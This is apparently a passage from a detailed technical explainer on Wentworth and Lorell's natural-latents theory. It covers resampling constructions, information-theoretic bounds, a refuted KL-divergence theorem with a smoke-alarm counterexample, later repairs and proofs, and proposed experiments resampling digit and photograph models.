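A natural next step is to split the forecast into parts that fade at different speeds and keep only the slow ones. Wentworth found that this works well in some respects but badly for information measured in bits, because a small error in a tiny probability can be a large error in its logarithm. Splitting the logarithms instead makes it harder to combine successive steps. He described these ideas as speculative. Later, in *Natural latents*, he and David Lorell put conditions directly on the summary instead of starting from a complete earlier state.

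The theorem also doesn't help when every variable interacts with every other, as in the mean-field magnet or the genome example. All the variables are then one edge apart, so no two are far enough apart for the theorem to apply.

Even in local systems, a longer run erases more of X^0, but the theorem then guarantees independence only at greater distances. In the two-dimensional magnet at its critical point, a patch 100 spins wide lasts about 22,000 sweeps, or 44,000 steps on the chessboard. By the time such patches have faded, the theorem guarantees independence only for regions at least 88,000 spins apart.

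## Can one round of resampling compute an abstraction?

In a noisy finite system, repeated resampling finds an abstraction only if someone stops it at the right time. Wentworth later wrote down conditions for a good summary instead and looked for one that satisfies them. In June 2024, he and Lorell showed that if a good enough summary exists, a single round of resampling produces one that is nearly as good.

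### Minimal latents

A latent is a variable that someone adds to a model of the observed variables. For example, nobody observes the bias of a die directly, but it explains why one batch of rolls helps predict the next. The distribution of the observed variables X stays fixed, so P(Λ | X) is enough to define a latent Λ. For the die, this is the distribution of the bias given the rolls.

A latent satisfies mediation if the observed variables X are independent once we know the latent. This condition alone is too weak, because a latent that copies all of X satisfies it. In December 2022, Wentworth therefore asked for the smallest mediator, called a minimal latent, which is a mediator whose information about X is also contained in every other mediator.

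A minimal latent must survive single-variable resampling. To see why, take all the variables except Xᵢ and treat them as a latent. They mediate, because once we know them only one variable is still uncertain, and it has nothing left to depend on. They must therefore contain everything that the minimal latent Λ reveals about X:

P(Λ | X) = P(Λ | all the variables except Xᵢ).

The right side doesn't involve Xᵢ, so redrawing Xᵢ doesn't change what the state implies about Λ. This holds for every i, so in a finite system a minimal latent depends on X only through C, the connected component that contains the state.

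Every mediator also determines C. Once we know a mediator, the variables are independent, so their remaining possible values can occur in any combination, and all these combinations lie in the same component. Therefore, a minimal latent exists exactly when the variables are independent given C, in which case C is one.

This excludes most systems of interest. If every combination of values is possible, C is constant, so a minimal latent exists only if the variables are independent. Wentworth's first remedy was to consider infinite systems and let each finite group of variables remain dependent on finitely many others. A minimal latent must then survive the deletion of any finite group. For finite, noisy systems, he needed a definition that allows for errors.

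### Natural latents

*Natural latents* gave such a definition in December 2023. A natural latent satisfies mediation and redundancy, each to within an error measured in bits:

- The mediation error is the information that the observed variables still share once we know Λ. For two variables it is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), and for more it is Σ H(Xᵢ | Λ) − H(X | Λ).
- The weak redundancy error is I(Λ; Xᵢ | the others), the information about Λ that we lose by deleting Xᵢ.
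- The strong redundancy error is I(Λ; the others | Xᵢ), the information about Λ that we lose by keeping only Xᵢ.

For both kinds of redundancy, the latent's overall error is the largest of its errors across all i. A constant latent has no redundancy error but explains none of the shared information, while a copy of X explains all of it but usually has a large redundancy error.

The 2023 definition used weak redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell later preferred strong redundancy because it gives better bounds. They suggest grouping variables to achieve strong redundancy, for example by treating 500 rolls of a die as one variable.

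Natural latents are meant to help translate between different minds. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice and Bob agree on the odds of any bet about what they can observe, but their models may have nothing in common internally. Alice might explain a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob uses a complicated neural network. Alice wants to know which of her concepts must also appear in Bob's model.

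Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper, also called *Natural latents*, answers this for two observed variables. Suppose that Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, and that Alice's latent is redundant, meaning that she can compute it from either variable alone. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Alice's two results are independent too. But the two results are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Alice's latent is therefore constant given Bob's, which means that Bob's latent determines hers. Conversely, if every mediator Bob might use determines Alice's latent, then her latent must be redundant, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent.

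The argument still works with small errors. In the paper's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The second batch predicts whether the first had a majority of heads, with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty left. Any latent that makes the batches independent must predict this majority at least as well.

This guarantee requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions and to divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂. It also requires a natural latent to exist. *Natural latents* gives the example of two flips of a coin with unknown bias, which have no good natural latent because two flips are too few to identify the bias. But if every bias is equally likely, even a constant latent has a mediation error of only 0.08 bits, because the flips share only that much information. An error in bits therefore has to be compared with the amount of information the parts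 share.

A latent can also fail by being too precise. The exact frequencies of the six faces in 1,000 rolls fail both conditions as a substitute for the die's bias, because anyone who knows them and 999 of the rolls can work out the last roll. A bias sampled at random from its distribution given the rolls avoids this problem, because the randomness hides the last few digits of the frequencies.

### Redrawing every variable at once

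These definitions make it possible to test a proposed latent, but they don't produce one. The construction in *Calculating natural latents via resampling* does, using only the distribution of X. It redraws every variable simultaneously, each given the original values of the others, and treats the complete set of new values, X′, as the latent:

P(X′ = x′ | X = x) = ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ = x′ᵢ | the others have their values in x).

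An ordinary Gibbs sweep also redraws every variable once, but its later draws depend on the results of its earlier ones. Here every draw uses the old values, so the new values may not fit together. If two clocks never differ by more than an hour and now show 3:00 and 4:00, their new values could be 5:00 and 2:00. But each new value does fit the old values of the other variables, because X′ᵢ has the same joint distribution with them as Xᵢ does. Both theorems below depend on this.

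Suppose X₁, X₂ and X₃ are three batches of 500 rolls of the same biased die. To produce X′₁, we sample a bias from its distribution given the 1,000 rolls in X₂ and X₃, then roll a die with that bias 500 times. We produce X′₂ and X′₃ in the same way, sampling a new bias for each. The 1,500 new rolls depend on the old ones only through the three sampled biases.

When X is three bits with even parity, or many unrelated bits each stored twice, X′ is an exact copy of X. Endless resampling also preserved everything in these systems, but here X′ fails the strong redundancy condition. With k duplicated bits, a single variable contains only one of the k bits in X′, so the error is k − 1 bits.

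### Why redundancy is enough for X′

The first theorem says that if X′ is strongly redundant, it also mediates. Let E be the strong redundancy error of X′, and consider what X′ adds to Xᵢ as a source of information about the other variables:

E ≥ H(others | Xᵢ) − H(others | Xᵢ, X′).

1. X′ᵢ has the same relationship to the others as Xᵢ does, so H(others | Xᵢ) = H(others | X′ᵢ).
2. Knowing all of X′ leaves no more uncertainty than knowing X′ᵢ alone, so H(others | X′ᵢ) ≥ H(others | X′).
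3. Substituting these into the first line gives E ≥ H(others | X′) − H(others | Xᵢ, X′), and the right side is I(Xᵢ; others | X′).

So once we know X′, no variable shares more than E bits with the others combined. With n variables, the full mediation error is at most (n − 1)E. These bounds can fail for other latents, such as the constant latent.

### If any natural latent exists, X′ is one

The second theorem compares X′ with the best possible latent. Suppose some latent Λ over three variables has mediation error m and strong redundancy error r. Wentworth and Lorell prove that

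E ≤ 9m + 7r.

Their proof uses diagrams, but it can also be written in terms of mutual information:

1. Given any one variable, the other two share little information. X₁ contains all but r bits of what the others reveal about Λ, and Λ explains all but m bits of what X₂ and X₃ share. So I(X₂; X₃ | X₁) ≤ m + r. The same bound holds if X′₃ replaces X₃, because it has the same relationship to X₁ and X₂.
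2. X′ is weakly redundant. Suppose we delete X₂. The draw of X′₂ never used it. The draws of X′₁ and X′₃ did, but by step 1 it contributed at most m + r bits to each. We therefore lose at most 2(m + r) bits about X′.
3. Λ explains nearly everything that X and X′ share. By step 2, no variable alone contributes much to X′, so any information that X′ has about X must be present in more than one variable. Λ accounts for nearly all such overlaps. Adding up the errors for the three variables gives I(X; X′ | Λ) ≤ 2m + 6(m + r) = 8m + 6r.
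4. Each variable alone contains nearly all the information about Λ, with an error of r. Adding this gives E ≤ 8m + 7r, slightly better than the published bound.

Wentworth and Lorell call X′ "competitively optimal" because its errors are within a bounded factor of the best latent's. This bound can be used to prove that no good natural latent exists. For example, if E is 1.6 bits when X′ is computed for three variables, no latent can have both errors below 0.1 bits. Without such a theorem, a long unsuccessful search would leave open whether a good latent exists.

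The bound is useful when the best latent is almost perfect. Suppose we know that a coin's probability of heads is either 30% or 70%, and we have three batches of 500 flips. We can identify the right value almost with certainty from any one batch, so r is less than 10⁻¹⁵ bits, m is zero, and the theorem guarantees that X′ is almost perfect too.

For the die, however, the bound is uninformative. If every set of probabilities for the six faces is equally likely, all 1,500 rolls contain about 19 bits about the bias, while one batch contains about 15. So r is about 4 bits, and the theorem allows X′ an error of 28 bits, more than all the information X′ has about X. Larger batches don't help, because tripling the data always adds about 0.8 bits for each of the die's five unknown numbers. Step 1 also shows that for large batches, no latent can reduce m + r below about one bit.

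X′ itself does much better than its guarantee. With large batches, its strong redundancy error is about 3.9 bits and its mediation error is about 0.4 bits. For the bias, these errors are 4.0 bits and zero.

### Two variables, or more than three

The proof needs at least three variables, because step 1 compares two of them given a third. Wentworth and Lorell expected a proof for two variables to exist and to give better constants, but they hadn't found one.

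The second theorem is stated for any larger number of variables, but the constants 9 and 7 are correct only for small systems. Consider 24 bits that always contain an even number of ones. A constant latent has a mediation error of one bit and no redundancy error, so the bound for X′ would be 9 bits. But X′ is a copy of X, which contains 23 bits of information, and a single variable reveals only one of them, so the error is 22 bits.

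The steps above still work for n variables, but they give the weaker bound

E ≤ (n² − 1)m + (n² − n + 1)r.

For 24 variables, the constants are 575 and 553. It is usually better to combine the variables into three groups and apply the original theorem to those.

### The numerical check

Wentworth and Lorell tested the construction on 24 noisy measurements of one quantity θ. θ has a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation 1, and each measurement has an independent error with standard deviation 0.5. They computed X′ from the distribution of the measurements alone and compared it with θ. The table also includes a constant latent and gives all errors in bits.

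| Error | Constant latent | θ | X′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 24.6 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Strong redundancy | 0 | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Weak redundancy | 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The mediation result is impressive. X′ explains nearly all of the 24.6 bits of dependence among the measurements, although the calculation never used θ.

The strong redundancy result establishes very little. All 24 measurements together contain 3.30 bits about θ, but a single measurement contains only 1.16, so it misses about two thirds of the information. θ isn't a good natural latent by this standard, and X′ is about equally bad. The check also couldn't have contradicted the second theorem, because with m = 0 and r = 2.139 the theorem allows an error of about 15 bits, far more than the 3.3 bits X′ contains about X.

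Wentworth and Lorell conclude that no latent for this system has 9m + 7r below 2.13 bits. This is true, but it doesn't follow from their theorem, which they proved for three variables. If we take one measurement as given and split the other 23 into groups of 11 and 12, the two groups still share 1.21 bits. By the reasoning in step 1, m + r is therefore at least 1.21 bits for every latent.

Under the weaker 2023 definition, both θ and X′ are good natural latents here. *Natural latents* conjectured that X′ is a natural latent whenever one exists. The 2024 theorems prove this for strong redundancy, but Wentworth said in a later comment that the weak case was still open.

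### Do the theorems still hold?

In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published another claim about resampling, this one about redrawing the latent from a single observed variable, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Two months later, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (David Lorell, 2025) reported that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had shown the claim to be wrong, and proved a version with a different measure of error.

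The theorems about X′ don't depend on the false claim. X′ is produced by redrawing the observed variables, and neither proof redraws Λ from one of them. Both theorems therefore still hold for three variables with the original measure of error.

But X′ doesn't satisfy the stricter definition in the 2025 paper, which requires each observed variable to determine the latent almost completely. In the die example, X′ consists of 1,500 new rolls, and even someone who knew the bias exactly would have about 3,000 bits of uncertainty about them.

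### What the construction is for

X′ is also hard to interpret as an abstraction. In the die example, X′ is another list of 1,500 rolls, and someone without the concept of bias would still have to discover it from that list.

A commenter on *Calculating natural latents via resampling* asked how to find the natural latents in Llama, Meta's family of language models. Wentworth replied that people would typically find a candidate signal inside the model by any method, then check whether it satisfies the conditions. He now thought X′ was useful mainly for ruling out better natural latents, for example when designing a toy environment whose natural latents must be known before training begins. He had previously considered this sort of calculation the central use. When the commenter asked whether the checks would use statistical tests or analyze the model's mechanism, Wentworth called that a big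 open question.

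## Does approximate redundancy survive resampling?

Redundancy in real systems is almost never exact, so each redraw introduces a small error. The resampling argument needs a bound on how much these errors can build up. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved one for the simplest case, with two observed variables and one latent variable.

### One redraw of a latent

Let X₁ and X₂ be the observed variables, and let Λ be a latent that we can predict nearly as well from either one as from both. Suppose we discard Λ and draw a new value from P(Λ | X₁), ignoring X₂. This is equivalent to an ordinary update, in which we redraw X₂ given X₁ and then draw the latent from the new pair. By construction, X₂ gives no information about the new latent beyond what X₁ gives. It is an open question whether we can still predict the new latent nearly as well from X₂ alone as from both variables.

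Wentworth and Lorell measured the errors with KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler, which is another name for relative entropy:

KL(U || V) = Σ U(x) log₂ (U(x) / V(x)).

The divergence of U from V is the average number of bits someone loses by relying on the forecast V when outcomes come from U. Swapping the two distributions can change it. If a machine fails on 10% of days and the forecast is 0.1%, the divergence of the truth from the forecast is 0.53 bits. If the machine fails on 0.1% of days and the forecast is 10%, it is 0.14 bits. The divergence is infinite if the forecast gives zero probability to a failure that can happen.

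The theorem compares the original joint distribution P with three others. All four agree about X₁ and X₂ and differ only in how the latent depends on them:

- Q = P(X₁, X₂) P(Λ | X₁), where the latent comes from X₁ alone
- S = P(X₁, X₂) P(Λ | X₂), where it comes from X₂ alone
- R = P(X₁, X₂) Q(Λ | X₂), which takes Q and predicts its latent from X₂ alone.

The original redundancy errors are KL(P || Q) and KL(P || S), which equal the conditional mutual informations I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂). Q is the joint distribution after the redraw, so the new error is KL(Q || R). In this notation, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* claimed that

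KL(Q || R) ≤ 9ε, where ε is the larger of the two original errors.

The proof first keeps Λ with some small probability p and otherwise replaces it with a blank symbol. This multiplies every error in the theorem by exactly p, so a bound that holds for arbitrarily small errors should hold for errors of any size.

Next, the proof replaces KL divergence with the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√U − √V)², which is easier to handle. This is the ordinary squared distance between vectors whose entries are the square roots of the probabilities. If the distributions U and V are close enough, their KL divergence in nats is about twice this squared distance.

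Going from Q to R through P and S takes three steps, each of length at most √(ε/2). By the triangle inequality, the distance from Q to R is at most 3√(ε/2), so twice its square is at most 9ε.

### What the theorem was for

A day later, Wentworth and Lorell used the theorem in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". They call a natural latent stochastic if it may contain randomness that the observed variables don't determine. A deterministic natural latent must also have small H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), so that either variable nearly determines its value.

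A reader commenting on that proof suggested the example of a bathroom mirror that may be fogged and a person who may have goose pimples. Temperature explains why the two are related, but the exact temperature can't be inferred from either one, so temperature is at best a stochastic natural latent. "Cold enough to fog the mirror" could be a deterministic one if goose pimples appear at about the same temperature.

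Deterministic latents are attractive because they are nearly unique. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* proves that any two of them over the same variables contain nearly the same information. If a good stochastic latent always implied a good deterministic one, Wentworth and Lorell could work only with deterministic latents without losing generality.

The case with zero errors is easy. A stochastic natural latent can then contain at most the label of the state's connected component plus unrelated noise, and either observed variable determines that label. Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for the approximate case in April 2025, hoping the errors would grow by a factor of no more than two or three. In May they offered up to $1,000 for the related question of whether the most informative redundant latent always has a nearly deterministic version.

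Their own proof started by redrawing the latent from one variable, which made one redundancy error zero. The other redundancy error stayed within 9ε by the previous day's theorem. The mediation error also stayed within 9ε, because the redrawn latent and X₂ play interchangeable roles given X₁.

They then improved the latent until they could not reduce one error without raising another. For latents that start with one error at exactly zero, calculus at this optimum shows that any two values of the latent compatible with the same observation must make identical predictions about one of the variables. Such values can be merged without harm, and once they all have been, a single observed variable determines the latent.

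The redraw was essential. When Wentworth and Lorell optimised latents numerically without it, the results often lacked this property.

### A smoke alarm

Gillen and Harwood found the mistake in October, after a computer search produced a counterexample to the bound. A small example of the same kind shows what goes wrong.

Let X₁ be whether a smoke alarm sounds on a given night and X₂ be whether there is a fire. On one night in 1,000, there is a fire and the alarm sounds. On another one in 1,000, the alarm sounds without a fire. On all other nights, there is no alarm and no fire. Let the latent be X₂.

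Whether there is a fire is a good natural latent. Once we know it, the alarm and the fire are trivially independent. X₂ determines the latent, so the only error comes from the alarm, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about the fire on the two nights in 1,000 when it sounds, or 0.002 bits per night on average.

If we now redraw the latent from the alarm alone, the new value is "fire" on half the nights when the alarm sounds, whether or not there is a fire. On about one night in 2,000, the alarm is false but the latent reads "fire". Someone who knows only that nothing is burning would give this reading a probability of about 1 in 2,000, while someone who also hears the alarm would give it 50%. The first person's surprisal is therefore about ten bits higher on each such night, and KL(Q || R) is 0.0052 bits. The mediation error also rises from zero to 0.0052 bits.

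If false alarms and fires are both rarer, the original error shrinks in proportion, but each bad night costs more:

| Chance of a fire, and of a false alarm | Error before | Error after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻³ bits | 5.2 × 10⁻³ bits | 2.6 |
| 1 in a million | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ bits | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ bits | 5.1 |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.0 × 10⁻¹² bits | 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹ bits | 10 |
| 1 in 10⁹⁰ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹⁰ bits | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸⁸ bits | 75 |

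The ratio grows without limit, so no constant can replace the 9. The theorem fails even with its original requirement that every combination of values be possible, because giving the impossible combinations tiny enough probabilities barely changes the errors.

Redrawing the latent from X₂ instead would work here, since the fire determines the latent. But both redraws fail in a system that combines this pair with an independent copy in which X₁ and X₂ swap roles.

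The problem arises because KL divergence is asymmetric. The original errors are averages over P, under which the latent is never "fire" when nothing is burning, but the new error is an average over Q, under which it sometimes is. A small error under P therefore puts no useful limit on how much such nights add to the error under Q.

Gillen and Harwood's counterexamples also put nearly all the probability on one outcome. Both teams had at first taken such cases for rounding errors. Gillen explained in the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that he spent a full day looking for a bug before symbolic algebra confirmed a ratio above 10. He and Harwood then worked out a family of counterexamples in which the ratio goes to infinity.

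### The step that fails

The faulty step replaces KL divergence with Hellinger distance. This replacement requires the ratio of the two probabilities to be close to 1 for every outcome. Blanking out the latent makes the errors small but doesn't bring this ratio closer to 1, because it shrinks both probabilities by the same factor.

For example, suppose an event has probability z under U and z/100 under V. When z is small, KL(U || V) is about 3.6z in natural units, and twice the squared Hellinger distance is about 1.6z. Both go to zero with z, but their ratio stays at about 2.2. If the probabilities differ by a factor of a million instead, the ratio is about 6.4.

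As the probabilities shrink, the terms that the proof neglects vanish at the same rate as the terms it keeps. Wentworth and Lorell at first thought the flaw might be harmless because the neglected terms vanish, but they soon estimated a more than 80% chance that it was fatal to a large part of their theory.

The geometric argument in the last step is sound and proves a ninefold bound for squared Hellinger distance, but the conversion back to KL divergence fails.

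The error also affected the 2025 paper *Natural latents*, in which Wentworth and Lorell had focused on deterministic latents because they believed they could do so without losing generality. The paper's theorems didn't depend on the bad proof, but it was no longer clear how many systems they applied to.

### What does hold for KL divergence

While looking for a repair, Wentworth and Lorell proved a weaker statement, with some help from a language model:

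KL(P || R) ≤ KL(P || Q) + KL(P || S).

The left side compares R with the original distribution P, whereas the failed theorem compared R with Q. In the smoke alarm example, with fires and false alarms at one in 1,000, KL(P || R) is 0.0017 bits, below the limit of 0.002.

The proof has two steps:

1. S predicts the latent from X₂ by averaging P(Λ | X₁, X₂) over the possible values of X₁. R does the same with P(Λ | X₁). Averaging two sets of forecasts in the same way can't increase the KL divergence between them, so KL(S || R) ≤ KL(P || Q).
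2. The ratio of S to R depends only on X₂ and Λ, and P and S agree about those two. The divergence therefore splits exactly: KL(P || R) = KL(P || S) + KL(S || R). Substituting the first step gives the result.

Wentworth and Lorell had hoped for a similar inequality covering any pattern of dependence between variables, but Lorell found numerical counterexamples to the most general version.

### Many updates

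Wentworth and Lorell stated the inequality for two redraws, but the same two steps work again after every further one, and with any number of observed variables. Let P_k be the joint distribution of the starting state and a latent drawn from the state after k single-variable updates. Then

KL(P || P_k) ≤ kε,

where ε is now the largest weak redundancy error, the most information about Λ that is lost by deleting one variable. Errors measured from the original distribution therefore grow at most in proportion to the number of updates.

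This puts a lower limit on how long information lasts. If the final state is independent of the initial state, KL(P || P_k) equals I(Λ; X), all the information the system had about the latent. Losing all of it therefore takes at least I(Λ; X)/ε updates. For example, if the system contains one bit about a latent, and deleting any single variable loses at most 0.0001 bits of it, losing the whole bit takes at least 10,000 updates.

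The limit works well for a bit with many noisy copies. Deleting one copy loses an amount of information exponentially small in the number of copies, so the bit's guaranteed lifetime is exponentially long in that number.

The inequality gives a weak guarantee for a continuous quantity. In the numerical check with 24 noisy measurements, the system contains 3.30 bits about θ and deleting a measurement loses 0.030 bits, so the inequality guarantees that information survives for only about 110 updates, or fewer than five sweeps. But the relaxation time of the sum of the measurements is 93 sweeps. With n measurements, the guaranteed time grows only like ln n sweeps, and clearing the private details takes about as long. The inequality therefore can't show that there is a good time to stop resampling, even in a model where a direct calculation finds one.

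### A measure with a triangle inequality

On 31 October 2025, Lorell published a theorem that keeps the original goal and changes the measure of error. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* uses

JS(U || V) = ½ KL(U || M) + ½ KL(V || M), where M is the average of U and V.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between distributions U and V, then draws an outcome from the chosen one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between U and V is the information the outcome gives about the coin, so it is at most one bit. Unlike KL divergence, it is symmetric and its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

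Write ε₁, ε₂ and ε_med for the original JS errors of the two redundancy conditions and of mediation. After the latent is redrawn from X₁, the first error is zero and the others satisfy

new ε₂ ≤ (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)² and new ε_med ≤ (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)².

Every error after the redraw is therefore at most 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε_med).

The proof for redundancy goes from Q through P and S to R, as in August. The first two distances are √ε₁ and √ε₂. The last is at most √ε₁, because averaging two sets of forecasts in the same way can't increase their JS divergence either. If ε₁ and ε₂ are equal, the new error is at most nine times as large, the same constant as in the failed theorem for KL divergence. The proof for mediation is similar and goes through the distribution in which X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.

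In the smoke alarm example, the JS error was 0.00062 bits before the redraw and 0.00056 bits after. The ratio of the error after to the error before stays near 0.9 however rare the fires and false alarms become.

The theorem covers one redraw. For repeated redraws, the triangle inequality gives a better bound than applying the theorem's fivefold bound repeatedly, which grows exponentially. If each original error is at most ε, the square root of the JS divergence from the original distribution grows by at most √ε per redraw, so the divergence after k redraws is at most k²ε. With ε at 0.0001 bits, this bound reaches one bit, the largest possible value, after 100 redraws and is uninformative from then on.

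### Which error matters?

KL divergence is the right measure for someone who has to act on a simplified model when the data follow a different distribution. It measures how many extra bits they need to compress the data using the model's probabilities, or how much they lose by betting with them, and a rare mistake can make either loss very large. The theorems about simultaneous redrawing and about which of Alice's concepts Bob must share also use KL divergence to measure error, so they don't automatically carry over to JS divergence.

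Jensen–Shannon divergence instead measures how well anyone could tell two models apart by looking at samples. Suppose someone sees one night's record of the alarm, the fire and the redrawn latent, and has to guess whether it came from Q or from R. With fires and false alarms at one in 1,000, the best possible guesser is right 50.05% of the time, so the redraw is harmless for this purpose.

The drawback of JS divergence is that it can be small even when the variables share a lot of information. Suppose the latent is a copy of a million-bit file with probability 1 in 1,000, and is otherwise blank. The latent and the file then share about 1,000 bits of mutual information, but the JS divergence between their joint distribution and the product of their marginals is at most 0.001 bits. That small error would badly mislead someone who cares about the file's contents.

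*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes two agents whose probability distributions have a very small KL divergence. One agent's natural latent is empty, while the other's contains a million bits about the observed variables. So even a good bound on errors within one model doesn't guarantee that an agent with a slightly different model will find the same abstraction.

Lorell found the choice of JS divergence somewhat ad hoc and wanted a better reason for it than that it made the proof work.

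### Deterministic latents without the redraw

The smoke alarm example refutes the claim about redrawing but not the larger conjecture. The fire itself is a deterministic natural latent, with a total error of 0.002 bits. Gillen and Harwood looked for, but didn't find, a system with no good deterministic latent.

Harwood pointed out that two simple deterministic latents are always available. A copy of X₁ mediates perfectly and has an error of H(X₁ | X₂), while a constant is perfectly redundant and has an error of I(X₁; X₂). The copy's error is small when the variables nearly determine each other, and the constant's is small when they are nearly independent. In the family of distributions that Gillen tested, the best deterministic latent switched from the copy to the constant as the correlation weakened, and its total error was at most about twice that of the best stochastic latent.

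A stochastic latent can sometimes do much better than a copy of either variable or a constant, although they hoped to prove otherwise. If X₁ and X₂ each contain the same long message plus a long private one, copying either variable gives a large error, and so does using a constant, but the shared message is a perfect natural latent.

In August 2026, Lorell proved the conjecture. For any two observed variables with finitely many values and any latent Λ, there is a function f of the observed variables such that

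I(X₁; X₂ | f) + H(f | X₁) + H(f | X₂) ≤ C × (the three stochastic errors of Λ added together),

where the errors are the original ones based on KL divergence, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the system. The first proof gave C = 1771.

Lorell spent about a month getting language models to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. He did not explain the proof in prose. Another researcher had already written a separate formal statement of the conjecture by hand, and the proof carried over to that version with a little extra code. This is useful because a checked proof can still prove something other than what its author intended.

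The theorem doesn't involve resampling, and the claim about redrawing remains false. It proves that a deterministic latent exists but gives no practical way to construct one. A later version of the proof does use the maximal correlation between X₁ and X₂, which determines how fast resampling the two variables erases information about their initial values.

Others, also using language models, quickly lowered the constant to 698 and then to 96, and proved that it can't be below 1.948. A further proof covers any number of observed variables and applies to weak redundancy, strong redundancy and everything in between. Its constant depends on the number of variables.

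The theorem can't be strengthened to guarantee a deterministic latent that mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and is nearly as redundant. Let X₁ be a fair coin toss and X₂ a record of it that is wrong 10% of the time, and let the latent reveal the toss with probability 1% and otherwise stay blank. This latent has a redundancy error of 0.0047 bits and mediates very slightly better than a constant does. Any deterministic latent that also mediates better than a constant has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, a hundred times as much. The stochastic latent avoids this larger error by mixing revealing the toss with staying blank, which a deterministic latent can't do. Lorell's theorem avoids the problem because it adds the errors together, so the constant latent can satisfy it despite mediating slightly worse.

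The constant C is still too large for the theorem to be useful in many familiar cases. For two batches of 500 die rolls, the die's bias is a stochastic latent with a total error of about 5 bits. With C = 96, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 480 bits, but a latent that always takes the same value already has an error of about 13 bits. Lorell expects the true value of C to be between 2 and 5, and only values near the bottom of that range would bring the bound below 13 bits.

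## What survives when trained models resample real data?

Nobody knows the true joint distribution of photographs or paragraphs, so experiments on real data have to resample from a trained model's approximation. These models usually give every combination of values some probability, so nothing survives endless resampling. An experiment can only measure which features last longest. If Wentworth is right, the longest-lasting features should be the ones that people and trained networks use as concepts.

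### Direct tests

In *The Plan 2022 Update*, Wentworth mentioned two attempts to calculate natural abstractions on a computer. He hadn't written up either one, and he didn't say whether he used resampling. He and Jeffery Andrade had both tried the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and this "basically did not work". He had also looked for "local" abstractions in a neural network that generates images, and thought this worked quite well. He didn't define "local" or describe what he found, so this is hardly evidence either way.

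If Wentworth and Andrade used anything like resampling, the first failure isn't surprising. Suppose the variables are the cells of the grid at every moment. Each cell after the first moment is determined by nine cells one moment earlier, so redrawing it gives back the old value, and most of the history never changes. Wentworth had already listed deterministic computation among the loopholes in his argument.

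Chan and colleagues proposed a more direct test in 2023, using MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. A model would first learn to predict each pixel from all the others. The experimenter would then use it to redraw one image pixel by pixel, for many sweeps. The optimistic prediction was that a slanted 6 would remain a slanted 6, perhaps in an idealised form, but lose its accidental details.

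They saw a risk that the model would give high probability to some images that don't look like digits. Such errors matter more here than in most uses of a model, because a long run of resampling tends to reach whatever images the model considers probable, including those it's wrong about. Some digits might also last much longer than others. Some handwritten 4s are hard to tell from 9s, so small changes could turn one into the other without passing through an improbable image, while a 0 can't become a 1 as easily.

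Wentworth replied that he had run simple checks on MNIST networks the previous summer, but that they were about information at a distance, not redundancy. Nobody appears to have published results from the pixel-by-pixel test since then. In *The Plan 2025 Update*, Wentworth and Lorell wrote that natural latents were no longer their main focus.

### Chains that stay on one digit

Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues (2012) had resampled MNIST digits a decade earlier, for a different reason, in *Better Mixing via Deep Representations*. They used a restricted Boltzmann machine, a model with one layer of pixels and one layer of hidden units. The pixels are independent of each other given the hidden units, and vice versa, so the sampler can redraw a whole layer at once. Alternating between the layers is Gibbs sampling with two large blocks.

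The chain stayed on the same image throughout a sequence of 25 samples. When Bengio and colleagues added a second hidden layer and sampled there, the chain moved freely from one digit to another. They regarded staying on one digit as a fault and the second layer as a way to fix it.

The digit's persistence is encouraging for the resampling argument, but the rest of the image persisted too, and the argument requires the details to fade much sooner than the digit. A run of 25 samples is too short to show whether they would have done so eventually. The hidden layer had about a thousand units, probably enough to store many details of an image while the sampler redrew its pixels.

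The contrast between the layers comes from the choice of variables. Bengio and colleagues imagined a collection of images in which some are negatives, with black and white reversed. Turning an image into its negative means changing most of its pixels, so resampling one pixel at a time would preserve whether it is a negative for a very long time. If a single high-level unit records whether the image is a negative, one update can change that. The same fact therefore looks like an abstraction when the pixels are resampled but like a passing detail when the high-level units are.

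How long a digit survives resampling also depends on the quality of the model. Early in training, a model spreads probability over blurred images that lie between the classes, so the chain easily crosses from one class to another. As the model improves, those images become improbable and the crossings become rare. If a digit disappeared quickly in the test that Chan and colleagues proposed, a poor model might be the reason.

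*Deep Generative Stochastic Networks Trainable by Backprop* (2013) describes chains that repeatedly corrupt an example and restore it, and points out a trade-off in how much to corrupt. Light corruption is easy to undo, but the chain then rarely jumps between separate groups of likely images. Heavier corruption makes the jumps more frequent but the restoration harder.

### Adding noise to a photograph and removing it

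Image generators make this kind of experiment possible with photographs. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and cleans it in many small steps. If it starts instead from a real photograph with some noise added, it produces a clean image that shares some features with the original.

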